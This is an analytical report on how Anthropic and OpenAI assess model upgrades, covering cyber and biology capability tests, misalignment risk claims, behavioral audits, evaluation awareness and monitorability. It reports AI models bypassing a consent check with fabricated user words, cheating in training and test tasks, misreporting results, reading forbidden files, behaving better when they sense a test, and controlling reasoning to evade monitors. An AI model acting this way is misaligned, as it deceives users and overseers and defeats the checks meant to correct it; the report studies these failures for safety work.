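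Under the formula behind the Epoch Capabilities Index, a gain in ability multiplies the odds of success by e^(α × gain), where α is the test's slope. If the same gain in general ability produced both results, the Firefox test's slope would have to be about 7.5 times that of SWE-bench Pro (ln(79) / ln(1.8)). The slopes of WeirdML and ARC-AGI, Epoch's examples of a gentle and a steep test, differ by a factor of only 2.6. Either the Firefox test is unusually steep or Mythos 5 had improved more at exploits than at software work in general.

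A small improvement in a model can probably raise its score on this test a lot, for two reasons. First, all the crashes come from one program, and part of the task is to work out which of them can lead to an exploit. A model that learns to use one or two good flaws could therefore succeed in many of the 250 attempts. Second, an exploit takes several steps, and a model that fails at the last one gets no credit for a working exploit, so a modest gain in reliability near the end of the task could raise the score a lot. Opus 5 achieved at least partial success almost as often as Mythos 5, but it produced a working exploit in only 60% of those attempts, compared with 98% for Mythos 5.

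A model can get better at hacking without being trained for it. Opus 5's exploit rate was six times that of Opus 4.8, yet Anthropic describes Opus 5 in its system card as a general-purpose model without specific training for cyber tasks, and attributes its cyber skills to general gains in capability.

However, the step from Opus 4.8 to Mythos 5 was not a small upgrade, because Mythos is a larger class of model. Mythos Preview had also shown most of the new cyber ability two months earlier. The 80-point jump therefore mostly reflects the difference between two classes of model, not the effect of a 0.1 version increase. According to Epoch AI, skeptics have argued that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of cyber benchmarks.

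The step from Mythos 5 to Mythos 5.1 is closer to that case. The coding score rose by 1.2 points, which could be noise, while failed attempts to exploit Firefox fell from 29 to 5. Anthropic calls this a small increase in exploit ability, and the test is now saturated. The test leaves out Firefox's sandbox and other defenses, and Mozilla fixed the flaws in Firefox 148, so the 98% figure is not the chance of breaking into someone's browser.

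Mythos 5.1 was no better than Mythos 5 at finding flaws on OSS-Fuzz, where its rate was 1.3 points lower. Three models with very different exploit rates scored between 78.7% and 80.0% on this test, so it may have a practical ceiling that hides further progress. The increase from 13 to 17 top scores is not much evidence of progress either, since the difference between two counts of that size would vary by about 5 through chance alone. The gap between Mythos 5.1's 17 top scores and Opus 5's 4 is stronger evidence of a real difference.

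Who benefits from an upgrade depends partly on whether it improves finding flaws or exploiting them, because defenders need to find flaws in their own code and attackers need working exploits. Fable 5.1 lets all users search source code for flaws but blocks searches in compiled programs, which attackers are more likely to need. Opus 4.8 usually answers the requests that Fable 5.1's classifiers flag, so Anthropic concludes that Fable 5.1 gives the general public no more help with cyberattacks than Opus 4.8 does. This is true only as long as the classifiers catch requests for such help.

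### Can a coding score serve as a warning?

Cyber tests are worth running even after a small coding gain, and a large gain is a good reason to run them early. Results on SWE-bench Pro gave almost no indication that Mythos 5.1 would write exploits more reliably. Terminal-Bench 4.0, on which Fable 5.1 gained 14 points, would have been a better indicator.

OpenAI's upgrade from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra followed the same pattern, with almost no gain on DeepSWE but a large one on Terminal-Bench 4.0. In tests by the security company Irregular, Astra solved 86 of 226 real-world hacking challenges, up from 34 for Sol. Newer tests of long technical tasks have more room to show progress. They also require skills, such as running commands and recovering from errors, that are closer to those an attacker needs.

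But even a good coding test can't show which dangerous skill has improved. Terminal-Bench would have suggested a general gain for Mythos 5.1, whereas the cyber tests showed that it had become better at exploiting flaws but not at finding them. A developer can run automated cyber tests on the same snapshots as its coding tests, so it has little reason to rely on coding scores instead.

### Biology scores moved less

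Mythos 5 scored 56% on the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of multiple-choice questions about laboratory problems, up from 47% for Opus 4.8. This gain is close to the one on SWE-bench Pro but very different from the one on the Firefox test. Both models scored more than twice the human expert average of 22.1%.

Before testing Mythos 5.1, Anthropic updated the software that runs this test so that it would support the thinking and effort settings of newer models. It then retested two older models, and they changed places:

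| Model | Old version | Updated version |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 56% | 59% |
| Opus 5 | 59% | 55% |
| Mythos 5.1 | – | 58% |

Opus 5's 3-point lead became a 4-point deficit because of changes in how the test ran, not changes in either older model. Comparing Mythos 5's original score with Mythos 5.1's new score shows a 2-point gain, but on the updated test Mythos 5.1 scores 1 point lower than Mythos 5. Anthropic doesn't consider these differences meaningful, and a gap of a few points between versions on this test isn't evidence of a change in risk.

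Two longer tests, in which the model plans virology work from start to finish, are similarly hard to interpret. Anthropic treats a score above 0.80 as notable. Mythos 5 scored 0.77 and 0.91, while Mythos 5.1 scored 0.81 and 0.87. Only the newer model exceeded 0.80 on both tests. But Anthropic had attributed Mythos 5's 0.77 to shorter answers that left out small steps the graders rewarded, so a model could pass 0.80 by writing more.

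The strongest sign of dangerous ability came from an exercise in which six PhD biologists, each paired with an expert in using language models, had 16 hours to design a defense against an imaginary engineered crop disease. Three of the biologists specialized in plant diseases. With Mythos 5, two of the three nonspecialist teams beat all three specialist teams on both scientific quality and feasibility. The graders estimated that the plans would have taken 40 to 95 working days to produce without AI tools, with an average of 72.5.

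That average is the graders' estimate, since no team did the task without AI. If it is right, two working days replaced more than 14 weeks. The plans were also only on paper. Anthropic couldn't test the biological designs from its pre-launch evaluations in a laboratory, so it doesn't know whether they would work.

Anthropic repeated the exercise for Mythos 5.1 with five biologists. This time the specialist teams did slightly better, although the graders couldn't reliably tell the two kinds of team apart. A nonspecialist team received the highest score for innovation. Seven of nine participants thought the task would have been impossible without the model. Anthropic doesn't give an estimate of working days for this round. With so few teams, the different ranking could easily be due to who took part rather than a change in the model.

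The red teamers also found little change. Two chemists rated Mythos 5.1 as equal to Mythos 5 and comparable to a knowledgeable expert, but a third found it a very weak assistant and gave it a zero. Reviewers reported calculations off by a factor of ten or more, guesses presented as established figures, and plans that ignored limits on staff and laboratory space. Users who knew how to challenge the model caught more of these errors. Passages that Mowshowitz quotes from the Mythos 5.2 card describe related problems with judgment.

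These weaknesses are the main reason Anthropic decided that neither Mythos 5 nor Mythos 5.1 had passed CB-2, its threshold for a model's ability to replace scarce weapons specialists. It judged that Mythos 5 was close to the threshold and called the decision "much less clear and obvious" than for earlier models. Anthropic still added classifiers to Fable 5 that restricted advanced biology research, and applied the same protections to Fable 5.1.

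OpenAI's results for Astra show an even sharper contrast between fields. OpenAI used four prediction tests to judge whether Astra was close to the "Critical" level in biology, and Astra scored below the threshold on all four. On one, predicting whether modified gene-therapy viruses would assemble correctly, Astra scored 0.528 and GPT-5.6 Sol 0.529, and the threshold was 0.600. On a test of protein function, the score rose from 0.30 to 0.40, still below the threshold of 0.60. OpenAI considers the thresholds preliminary and set them partly by surveying 14 outside experts.

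SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, found that Astra did about as well as Sol on one test of biological knowledge and worse on another. But when asked to rebuild biological AI models from published papers, which is largely software work, Astra reached 83% of the published performance, compared with 69% for Sol. Coding gains may therefore increase biological risk mainly through biology work done on a computer, which laboratory knowledge tests don't measure.

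### How GPT-5.3-Codex came to be treated as "High"

OpenAI released GPT-5.2-Codex, a version of GPT-5.2 for agentic coding, on December 18, 2025, and rated it below "High" in cybersecurity. It released GPT-5.3-Codex 49 days later and treated it as "High." A model reaches that level if it removes a bottleneck on the number of serious cyberattacks people can carry out. It could do so by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets, or the discovery and use of flaws that matter in real attacks.

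OpenAI studied past attacks that had caused severe harm and concluded that each had required three skills: finding advanced exploits, carrying out an attack from start to finish, and working consistently. It chose a test for each skill. According to its *Addendum to GPT-5.2 System Card* (2025), GPT-5.2-Codex fell short on consistency, because even occasional mistakes would interfere with large-scale attacks.

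| Test | Skill | GPT-5.2-Codex | GPT-5.3-Codex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Professional hacking puzzles | Finding and using flaws | – | Same as GPT-5.2-Codex |
| CVE-Bench | Consistency | 87% | 90% |
| Cyber Range | Complete attacks | 53% | 80% |

GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model to pass OpenAI's thresholds on all three. The clearest improvement was on Cyber Range, a set of simulated networks where the model has to plan and carry out an attack. GPT-5.3-Codex solved 12 of 15 scenarios, up from 8 for GPT-5.2-Codex. OpenAI had reported a 73% success rate for GPT-5.2-Codex in December, before it added four harder scenarios, all of which that model failed. GPT-5.3-Codex solved 10 of the 11 original scenarios. A scenario counts as solved if the model succeeds in at least one of 16 attempts, so these results don't measure how reliably a model succeeds.

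The evidence from CVE-Bench, which was supposed to measure reliability, is much weaker. OpenAI ran 34 of its tasks three times each. With 102 attempts per model, the 3-point gap between the models has a standard error of about 4.5 points, even if the attempts are independent. GPT-5.2-Codex had missed the required level of consistency, and its successor scored above that level because of a difference that could easily be luck. OpenAI calls the two models' performance comparable.

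OpenAI wrote that it lacked definitive evidence that GPT-5.3-Codex had "High" cybersecurity capability but couldn't rule it out, and took precautions. Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, was less careful on X, calling it OpenAI's first model that "hits 'high'" for cybersecurity, according to Fortune (2026).

Irregular's results were mixed too. The new model succeeded more often than GPT-5.2-Codex on simulated network attacks (86% versus 68%), slightly less often on finding and exploiting flaws (72% versus 75%), and about as often on avoiding detection. It solved none of the scenarios in CyScenarioBench, a test of long, multi-stage attacks. Irregular's *Model Evaluation* describes the "High" rating as a conservative choice about deployment. That seems right, since an incorrect "High" rating inconveniences some users, while an incorrect lower rating could leave a dangerous model without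 the extra safeguards.

OpenAI's coding tests would not have indicated a rise in dangerous capabilities. GPT-5.3-Codex performed about as well as its predecessor on an internal test of software changes, and slightly worse at diagnosing problems that had delayed OpenAI's own research.

In response to the new rating, OpenAI trained the model to refuse harmful requests, monitored conversations in two stages and tracked risky behavior by account. People who often used the riskier cyber functions had to verify their identity through Trusted Access for Cyber. According to OpenAI's *Cyber Safety*, the company also sent high-risk traffic to GPT-5.2, a less capable model. The SB 53 complaint concerned a different safeguard.

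### How GPT-6 Astra reached "Critical"

OpenAI kept GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July 2026, in the "High" category, although its models had changed a lot within that category. Sol solved 6 of 10 CyScenarioBench challenges at least once, while GPT-5.3-Codex had solved none.

A model reaches the next category if it can, without human help, find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems and build working exploits for them. It also reaches that category if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when given only a general goal.

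OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (August 7, 2026) that it could no longer rule out this level for Astra. Internal tests over the previous few days had shown significant advances in agentic coding and cybersecurity. OpenAI began tightening controls immediately, without waiting for a firm conclusion. It paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet the new requirements, isolated its test environments, strengthened the encryption of the weights and monitored all agentic use of the model.

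Twenty-five days later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) gave a firmer judgment, reporting that the model did meet the "Critical" threshold. Astra had a perfect score on ExploitBench, but that test uses older flaws that the model might have seen in training. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it had been given, then recalled a different known flaw and used that instead. For better evidence, OpenAI built a new version from 20 serious flaws disclosed after Astra's training data ended. Astra still did much better than Sol, and it discovered two previously unknown flaws.

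OpenAI's experts also gave Astra a browser and an operating system to attack in a laboratory. They supervised for safety but weren't allowed to suggest ideas. Astra took 29 hours to build a working attack on the browser, but the experts found that this copy of the browser lacked some of the usual protections. Adapting the attack to the official release took another 12 hours. Astra gained full control of the operating system from an ordinary user account within 12 hours. These runs used up to 64 copies of the model at a very high effort level, so they show what a well-funded user might achieve rather than what a typical request would produce.

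Irregular's findings were somewhat less alarming. Astra found serious unknown flaws in browsers, phones and cloud databases, and solved 9 of 10 CyScenarioBench challenges. But OpenAI reports that Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and that Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges. The published evidence is strong for some well-defended systems but doesn't settle whether Astra's abilities extend to "many" of them.

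The rating is also hard to compare with Anthropic's because the two companies use different definitions and tests. Mythos 5.1 remains in the lower of two cyber risk tiers in Anthropic's compliance framework, although Anthropic says the model is getting closer to the upper one. The upper tier requires fully autonomous operations and new offensive methods, which Anthropic has not seen from the model. The labels alone don't show that Astra is more dangerous than Mythos 5.1.

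Before releasing Astra, OpenAI trained it to resist jailbreaks. In tests of cyber jailbreaks, the refusal rate rose from 59% for Sol to 91.5% for Astra. OpenAI also sets stricter limits on accounts it considers risky. It gave the most advanced cyber functions first to a small group of testers and plans to widen access for defenders through a program called Daybreak Blue.

OpenAI also extended its internal monitoring to customers' use of Astra as an agent. The monitors can stop a task that appears unauthorized, and OpenAI warned that they would sometimes interrupt legitimate work, including long tasks unrelated to cybersecurity. In ChatGPT and Codex, a user may be able to review the action and continue, but in the API the task stops.

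## How much of the previous version's safety assessment still holds?

Between risk reports, Anthropic assesses a new model by listing which parts of the last report's safety argument have changed. When it released Mythos 5.1 in September 2026, Anthropic kept all eight of the August report's main claims about misalignment (the possibility that a model acts against its developers' intentions). It had new evidence against one claim and weaker evidence for two others.

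Assessing a model by its differences from the previous version avoids a lot of repetition. The August report has 186 pages, while the misalignment update in the 5.1 card takes up about two. Readers can quickly see what Anthropic thinks has changed. But a claim can go unexamined for several releases if nobody has a specific reason to revisit it.

Anthropic used an earlier form of the method in 2025. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), the company rated the sabotage risk from Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 as very low but not negligible, and extended that judgment to future models within a stated scope. Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 fell outside the conditions Anthropic had set. Under that system, the whole argument either covered a new model or didn't. By assessing each claim separately, Anthropic can report that one part of the argument has weakened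 without redoing the rest.

### The eight claims

The August report covers Mythos 5 and an unreleased model that is slightly more capable overall. Anthropic considers eight ways a misaligned model could contribute to a catastrophe, such as sabotaging safety research, hiding flaws in code, corrupting the training data of later models or copying itself to outside computers.

It divides misalignment into three kinds: misalignment it already knows about, unknown misalignment that affects a model's behavior almost everywhere, and unknown misalignment that appears only in certain situations. For each kind, the risk is roughly

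chance that it exists × harm it would cause × chance that nobody prevents the harm

Most of the eight claims are reasons to think that one or more of these factors is small.

| | Claim in the August report | Update for Mythos 5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Models are unlikely to be good at secretly undermining oversight | Some new evidence against it, but "not significantly weaker" in Anthropic's view |
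| 2 | The expected harm from known misalignment is low | Unchanged |
| 3 | Severe unknown misalignment that affects behavior everywhere is very unlikely | Weaker evidence for one supporting argument |
| 4 | The expected harm from severe unknown misalignment in certain situations is low | Weaker evidence for one supporting argument |
| 5 | Anthropic would probably prevent catastrophic harm from the kinds of misalignment in claims 2 and 4 | None |
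| 6 | Anthropic would be somewhat likely to prevent catastrophic harm from the kind in claim 3 | None |
| 7 | The eight routes cover the important dangers | None |
| 8 | The risk from misalignment that someone deliberately builds into a model is low | None |

Claim 1 matters most because much of the evidence for the other claims is that Anthropic has looked for severe misalignment and found none. That is reassuring only if a misaligned model couldn't hide it. Suppose, using invented figures, that there is a 1% chance of unknown misalignment that affects behavior everywhere, and a 30% chance that nobody would prevent the resulting harm. The chance of harm is then 0.3%. If models turn out to be good at hiding their actions, the 1% and the 30% are both too low. Raising them to 5% and 80% makes the chance of harm 4%, about 13 times as high.

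Anthropic supports Claim 3 with four arguments. First, earlier models with similar training showed no such misalignment. Second, when researchers deliberately trained a model to be misaligned, its bad behavior was easy to spot. Third, misalignment is unlikely to appear in use if it didn't appear in training. Fourth, the tests before launch give misalignment many chances to show up. Anthropic became less confident in the second argument after the incident involving Hugging Face.

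Claim 5 assumes that a misaligned model would probably have to try several times, that some attempts would happen where Anthropic monitors the model, that the monitors would catch at least one, and that Anthropic would respond in time. This argument works better for gradual harm than for a single irreversible act, which Anthropic covers with a separate argument. Claim 7 is harder to test because it rests largely on Anthropic having thought carefully and found no other important routes to harm.

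### What changed for Mythos 5.1

Mythos 5.1 was the first Claude model to do better than Mythos Preview on some of Anthropic's tests of covert action. But Anthropic had also strengthened its monitoring, and it concluded that the new model was not significantly better at evading it. Claim 1 therefore depends on both the model and its monitors, and Anthropic has to keep improving the monitors for the claim to stay true.

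The evidence for claims 3 and 4 was weaker because Anthropic's employees had used Mythos 5.1 less than they had used Mythos 5 by the time of the August report. Rare behavior is more likely to appear when a model is used heavily. If a model does something in one of every 100,000 responses, there is a 37% chance that it won't happen in the first 100,000, but less than a 1% chance that it won't happen in the first 500,000. When releases are a month or two apart, there will usually be less evidence of this kind about the newest model than about earlier ones.

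Anthropic didn't think this changed its overall confidence much, because several other arguments support each claim. That is reasonable, but the arguments aren't fully independent. For example, the good record of earlier models counts for less if those models could have hidden something.

For Claim 2, Anthropic compared Mythos 5.1 with Mythos 5, its previous most capable model, and found no sign of higher risk. It didn't use Opus 5 as the baseline, though Opus 5 behaved slightly better than Mythos 5.1 in testing. Choosing Mythos 5 makes some sense for a report on catastrophic risk, since it was the stronger released model that the August argument covered. But a customer moving from Opus 5 would learn more from a comparison with that model.

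Anthropic also had Mythos 5 compare a draft of the card's alignment section with the company's internal discussions. Anthropic published the resulting review, which it described as experimental. The review called the draft "accurate and unusually candid" but noted that it omitted some known gaps in the tests. An older model from the same line is a weak substitute for an independent reviewer, although Mythos 5 could use internal messages to check for omissions that outsiders couldn't see.

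### Why the rating is "low"

On Anthropic's scale, "low" is a worse rating than "very low."

| Date in 2026 | Document | Rating of misalignment risk |
|---|---|---|
| February | Risk report | Very low |
| April | Update for Mythos Preview | Very low, but higher than for earlier models |
| June | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 card, as corrected | Very low |
| August | Risk report | Low |
| September | Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 card | Low |
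| November | Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 card | Low |

Anthropic acknowledged in April that a new model had raised the risk, but not enough to change the label. The label changed in the August 14 report, and The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* notes that this change led most of the news coverage. No new release caused the change. Mythos 5 had the same weights in August as in June, when its card rated the risk "very low."

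Anthropic raised the rating because of incidents in cybersecurity tests, which outside evaluators had caught and its own alignment tests had missed. It still thought its arguments probably supported a lower rating, but the incidents had made it less certain. In a follow-up letter, the office of Texas Rep. Casar complained that Anthropic had not fully answered whether the three incidents it found in 141,006 test runs were the only ones. The office also asked how close one model had come to obtaining funds it had tried to get.

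The September card kept the rating because none of the updated claims implied a significant increase in risk. That reasoning is consistent, but the "low" rating came from doubts about how much Anthropic's tests could miss, and those doubts remain when a new model does about as well on the tests. Mowshowitz tentatively agreed with the same rating for Mythos 5.2, whose card also presents alignment risk as a set of changes.

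### The automated behavioral audit

According to Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026), calling a model safer than its predecessor means "it scored better on a set of evals someone built." Anthropic's broadest alignment eval is its automated behavioral audit.

In each session, one AI model, the investigator, probes how the model under test behaves in a particular situation. It works from one of about 2,100 scenario descriptions, most of them written by people. The investigator can play the user, write the system prompt, supply tools, rewind the conversation and try again. In some sessions the tested model works on a real, isolated computer. Another model then reads the transcript and scores it on several dozen kinds of behavior. Anthropic runs about 4,100 sessions per model.

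The judge scores nearly every transcript for nearly every behavior, so a conversation about personal finance also gets a score for political propaganda. This makes the averages hard to interpret on their own. If a model's score for a behavior worsened by 4 points out of 10 in 80 sessions and stayed the same in the others, the average would change by only 0.08. Anthropic therefore uses the scores mainly to compare models.

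| Behavior | Mythos 5.1 vs. Mythos 5 | Mythos 5.1 vs. Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Misaligned behavior overall | Better | Slightly worse |
| Accepting claims of permission it can't verify | Similar | Worse |
| Bypassing human approval | Better | Slightly worse |
| Trying to get out of its isolated environment | Much better | Similar |
| Ignoring explicit limits | Better | Better |
| Falsely claiming to have finished a task | Better | Better |
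| Reasoning that is hard to follow or doesn't match its answers | Better | Slightly worse |

Opus 5 ranks best on overall behavior, followed by Mythos 5.1 and then Mythos 5. Mythos 5.1, the latest of the three, therefore improved on Mythos 5 but was slightly worse than Opus 5.

While monitoring internal use, Anthropic found that a model had bypassed an approval check. A deletion required the user's explicit consent, and the model passed the check by quoting words the user had never written. The audit weakly supports Anthropic's view that the model was only trying to finish its task, because the model was slightly less prone than Opus 5 to probe the limits of its environment without a reason.

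Mythos 5.1 also did worse on MASK, which tests whether a model will contradict its own beliefs under pressure. It was more likely to follow a system prompt that asked for false claims, such as that the moon landing was faked. Its reasoning described the claim as false but the request as "low-harm."

The product can behave differently from the model tested in the main audit. When Anthropic repeated about 720 conversation scenarios with its safeguards on, Fable 5.1 scored slightly worse than Mythos 5.1. The older models that take over flagged requests answered some that Mythos 5.1 would have refused. But the older models are less capable, so their answers may be less useful to someone trying to do harm.

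Anthropic lists several blind spots in the audit. Most sessions are in English, few are very long, and the investigator has to play any other AI agents. Flaws in a simulated computer can also reveal to the model that the situation isn't real. In one outside test, Fable 5.1 used a weakness in the tester's setup to read files it shouldn't have had access to. The tester then searched its older records and found that Fable 5 had done the same thing, which the earlier assessment had missed.

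### When can old evidence be reused?

Reynolds offers a way to decide which parts of an old assessment still apply. The central idea is that two well-supported steps don't automatically make a well-supported argument:

Warr(C₁) ∧ Warr(C₂) ⇏ Warr(C₂ ∘ C₁)

Here C₁ and C₂ are two inferences, Warr means that the evidence for an inference is good enough for its intended use, and C₂ ∘ C₁ means making C₁ and then C₂. Suppose Anthropic has good evidence that its audit predicts how Mythos 5 behaves in real use, and that Mythos 5.1 gets similar audit scores. It still can't conclude that Mythos 5.1 behaves similarly in real use, because the link between the audit and real use may not hold for the new model.

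To join two findings, an evaluator has to check that they concern the same system, cases, conditions, outcome and period, or supply evidence to bridge any difference. An upgrade always changes the system. Applied to a new version, Reynolds' approach gives roughly this division:

| Evidence from the old version | After an upgrade |
|---|---|
| Task definitions and scoring rules | Can carry over if nobody has changed them |
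| The old model's scores | Can serve as a baseline if the harness and judge are the same |
| Claims about what the model will write or do | Need evidence from the new model |
| Claims about how well monitors catch the model | Need tests of the new model with the current monitors |
| Checks that a model can't cheat on a task | Need repeating with the stronger model |

Knowing how a developer built a system can't replace testing what it produces. Reynolds gives the example of legal-research companies that advertised their AI tools as free of invented information because the tools looked up their sources. A later evaluation found invented information in the answers to more than 17% of queries. Similar training is some reason to expect Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1 to behave similarly, but new tests are still necessary.

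Anthropic ran into the problem in the table's last row while training Mythos 5.1. Some practice tasks showed the model a login screen without giving it a password, and rewarded it for guessing one. Anthropic had checked its practice tasks for such flaws with older models, which weren't capable enough to find some of them, and it hadn't rechecked older tasks after improving its methods. When Anthropic tested the behavior on new tasks, every Claude model in the comparison tried to get past the login screen every time. Anthropic then found that about half of its computer-use training environments rewarded cheating or made it possible, and removed them from future training until it could fix them.

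Evaluators also have to check which model produced the evidence. Prompt injection is an attack that hides instructions in something a model reads, such as an email or a web page. In one coding test, such attacks succeeded 9.3% of the time against Fable 5.1 and 2.7% of the time against Opus 5. However, the 9.3% mostly measures Opus 4.8, a model from May, which answered 95% of the requests sent to Fable 5.1 because the cyber classifier had flagged them. No attack succeeded among the 369 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself, although those may have contained milder attacks.

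### Does the model behave well because it notices the test?

Even a new test of the new model can be misleading if the model recognizes that it is being tested, which is called evaluation awareness. Anthropic looks for this awareness with a tool that translates a model's internal activity into ordinary language. In one audit session, an early snapshot of Mythos 5.1 spent many simulated months talking with an emotionally dependent user. It behaved well, repeatedly encouraging the user to rely on other people. Nobody had mentioned a test, but the tool's descriptions of the model's internal state included "reward-model scoring example."

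For the Mythos 5.2 card, an AI investigator with such tools reviewed the audit transcripts, and a judge scored each transcript from 1 to 10 for evaluation awareness. A score of 1 means there was no sign of awareness. Scores from 2 to 5 mean the evidence was weak or the awareness was unconnected to anything the model did. Scores of 6 or above mean the evidence connects the awareness to a specific choice the model made.

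| Model | Transcripts scoring 6 or higher |
|---|---|
| Opus 5 | 32% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 35% |
| Opus 5.5 | 36% |
| Mythos 5.2 | 43% |

The 43% excludes transcripts scoring 2 to 5, which can also involve some suspicion of a test. In the sessions it includes, Mythos 5.2 may have chosen to behave more carefully, give a shorter answer or ignore a danger that seemed fake, so the figure isn't a rate of misbehavior or concealment. In reviews of Mythos 5.1, Anthropic found cases where the model privately recognized a test and behaved well, and others where it took the forbidden action anyway.

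The main criticism comes from *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a LessWrong post. The post argues that Anthropic measured how often evaluation awareness influenced a choice, but gave little or no estimate of whether this made the model's behavior look better or worse, or by how much. It also says the card's wording leaves it unclear how common evaluation awareness was.

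Suppose two versions of a model both misbehave in 10% of sessions when awareness of being tested doesn't influence their choices, and in 2% when it does. If awareness influences 35% of the first version's sessions, the audit will find misbehavior in 7.2%. If it influences 43% of the second version's sessions, the audit will find 6.6%. The newer version would look safer without behaving any better in real use. If awareness made the models misbehave more often instead, the newer version would look more dangerous. Readers can't tell from Anthropic's published percentages which case applies.

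Two studies from November 2026 help fill the gap. The first, *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026), used a task that gives the model an obvious chance to cheat. Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of attempts, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark measuring agents' behavior. The same line barely affected Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57% of attempts without it and 53% with it.

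The experiment used one kind of task and took only a couple of days, and peralice calls the results very tentative. Fable 5.2 cheated less than Fable 5.1 even without the added line, so some of the improvement may be real. But the newer model may already have suspected it was being tested in some of those attempts. On another task, Fable 5.2 misreported the numbers its own code used, and it appeared not to have cheated until peralice noticed the discrepancy.

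The second study, by OpenAI researchers, suggests a different conclusion. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared six models' decisions in safety tests with their decisions in similar situations from real use. The situations were long tasks in which an agent comes across a warning, restriction or obstacle and has to decide what to do. All six models made the right decision less often in the tests than in real use.

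Telling the models that they were in a test made no significant difference, but telling them the correct purpose of the test raised their scores substantially, and telling them a wrong one lowered their scores. The gap between tests and real use was largest for the models that most often stated a wrong purpose. For example, an agent that thinks a test measures whether it finishes the job might ignore a warning that it would have respected in real use.

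The two studies are easier to reconcile than they seem, because the line that peralice added for Fable 5.2 stated both that the test was a benchmark and what it measured. If this explains the difference between the studies, Anthropic could make the 43% figure much more informative by also reporting what Mythos 5.2 inferred each test was about.

Anthropic could also compare behavior in the transcripts that scored above and below 6, but this wouldn't isolate the effect of awareness, because the more extreme scenarios are probably also easier to recognize as tests. A better experiment changes the model's awareness and keeps the scenario the same. Researchers have done this by suppressing the internal signals linked to being tested, which increased misaligned behavior in Claude Sonnet 4.5 but had little effect in a similar experiment on another model. Developers therefore can't assume that the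 result for one version holds for the next.

### When the new model is harder to monitor

An upgrade can also weaken the evidence a developer gets from reading a model's reasoning. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra has more control over its written reasoning than GPT-5.6 Sol and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. OpenAI based this mainly on tests in which it told the model to evade monitors, so the finding is about what Astra can do when instructed, not what it usually does.

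OpenAI found no evidence that Astra hides messages inside ordinary-looking text. It concluded that evasion may be largely limited to tasks that need little reasoning, because harder tasks require a model to write down more of its thinking.

OpenAI also considers Astra better aligned than Sol. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misaligned behavior. This is good evidence of improvement if the monitors catch the same share of bad behavior in both models. If they caught, to use invented figures, 80% of Sol's and only 40% of Astra's, the number of flags would halve even if the two models behaved equally badly. Monitors can also flag what a model does, which is harder to disguise than what it writes. But monitorability fell in the same upgrade as the number of flags, so the two changes are best considered together.

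Anthropic found weak evidence of the same problem in Mythos 5.1, which could control the content of its reasoning more reliably than most earlier Claude models. Both companies still use written reasoning to monitor their models. OpenAI wants to keep this kind of monitoring possible but also sees a need for audits that don't depend on what a model writes. Anthropic's tool for describing a model's internal activity is one attempt at this, and it has already detected a model presenting results from a simulation it had never run.

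## What can outside evaluators establish before a launch?

Outside evaluators can usually tell whether a new model continues the recent trend, and they can often find difficult tasks it still fails. They are less able to set an upper limit on what it can do or predict how it will behave in untested situations. METR had difficulty setting an upper limit when it tested Mythos 5 in June 2026. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, saw behavior it had not predicted in late July, when the same model targeted real people during a cybersecurity test seven weeks after Anthropic released it.

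### Three evaluations of Mythos

METR evaluated Mythos 5, 5.1 and 5.2 before their launches. Each time, it mainly wanted to know whether the model could take over research and development, especially in AI, because such a model might speed up the creation of more capable ones.

| | Mythos 5 | Mythos 5.1 | Mythos 5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summary published | June 9 | September 1 | November 9 |
| Access | API | API, with the model's reasoning visible | API |
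| Time and snapshot | – | 10 business days | "Model 3 Early" snapshot, observations from September 23 |
| METR's own tests | 38 hard software tasks and an open-ended research task | A research report, a contest to train a small model quickly, and judging conceptual arguments | Including the same training contest |
| Information from Anthropic | A small amount | Scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire and an interview | Including a questionnaire and an interview |
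| Conclusion | Roughly on trend, and probably unable to automate projects of several weeks | Probably more capable than public models, but below expert level in research judgment | A substantial step above Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers, but unlikely to fully automate AI R&D |

Mythos 5 generally did better on the 38 software tasks than an early snapshot of Mythos Preview. METR's doubts about the model came from watching it work. It sometimes misread nuanced instructions, and on the research task it focused on poorly chosen measures of success. METR wrote that it would need more time, tests and information from the developer to make a more confident judgment.

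For Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) relied on a questionnaire that covered the model's abilities and factors that affect how well Anthropic can control it. The interview was with a member of the Anthropic team that gathers information on AI R&D.

These evaluations cover less than a reader of the system cards might assume. In September, METR also tested Claude Opus 5.5 on five tasks over 10 business days. METR (2026) asked whether using the model would dramatically accelerate AI R&D at Anthropic, and whether AI had already done so during the model's development. METR did not try to verify that Anthropic had complied with its own policy thresholds, or to assess the model's alignment.

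METR (2026) lists a pre-launch evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol among its work. The outside tests of GPT-6 Astra, by Irregular and SecureBio, concerned misuse instead. Irregular still had challenges that Astra couldn't solve, so it could describe a limit to the model's abilities, which METR could not do for Mythos 5.

### Why METR relies more on the developer

In late 2025, METR could still measure an upgrade with its own tasks. It estimated that OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had a time horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes, with a range of 1 hour 15 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes, and called the model a "low-risk incremental improvement." That judgment also depended on the assumption that OpenAI hadn't changed the model's architecture or training incentives in a way that affected the risk. Outsiders can't verify that from test scores.

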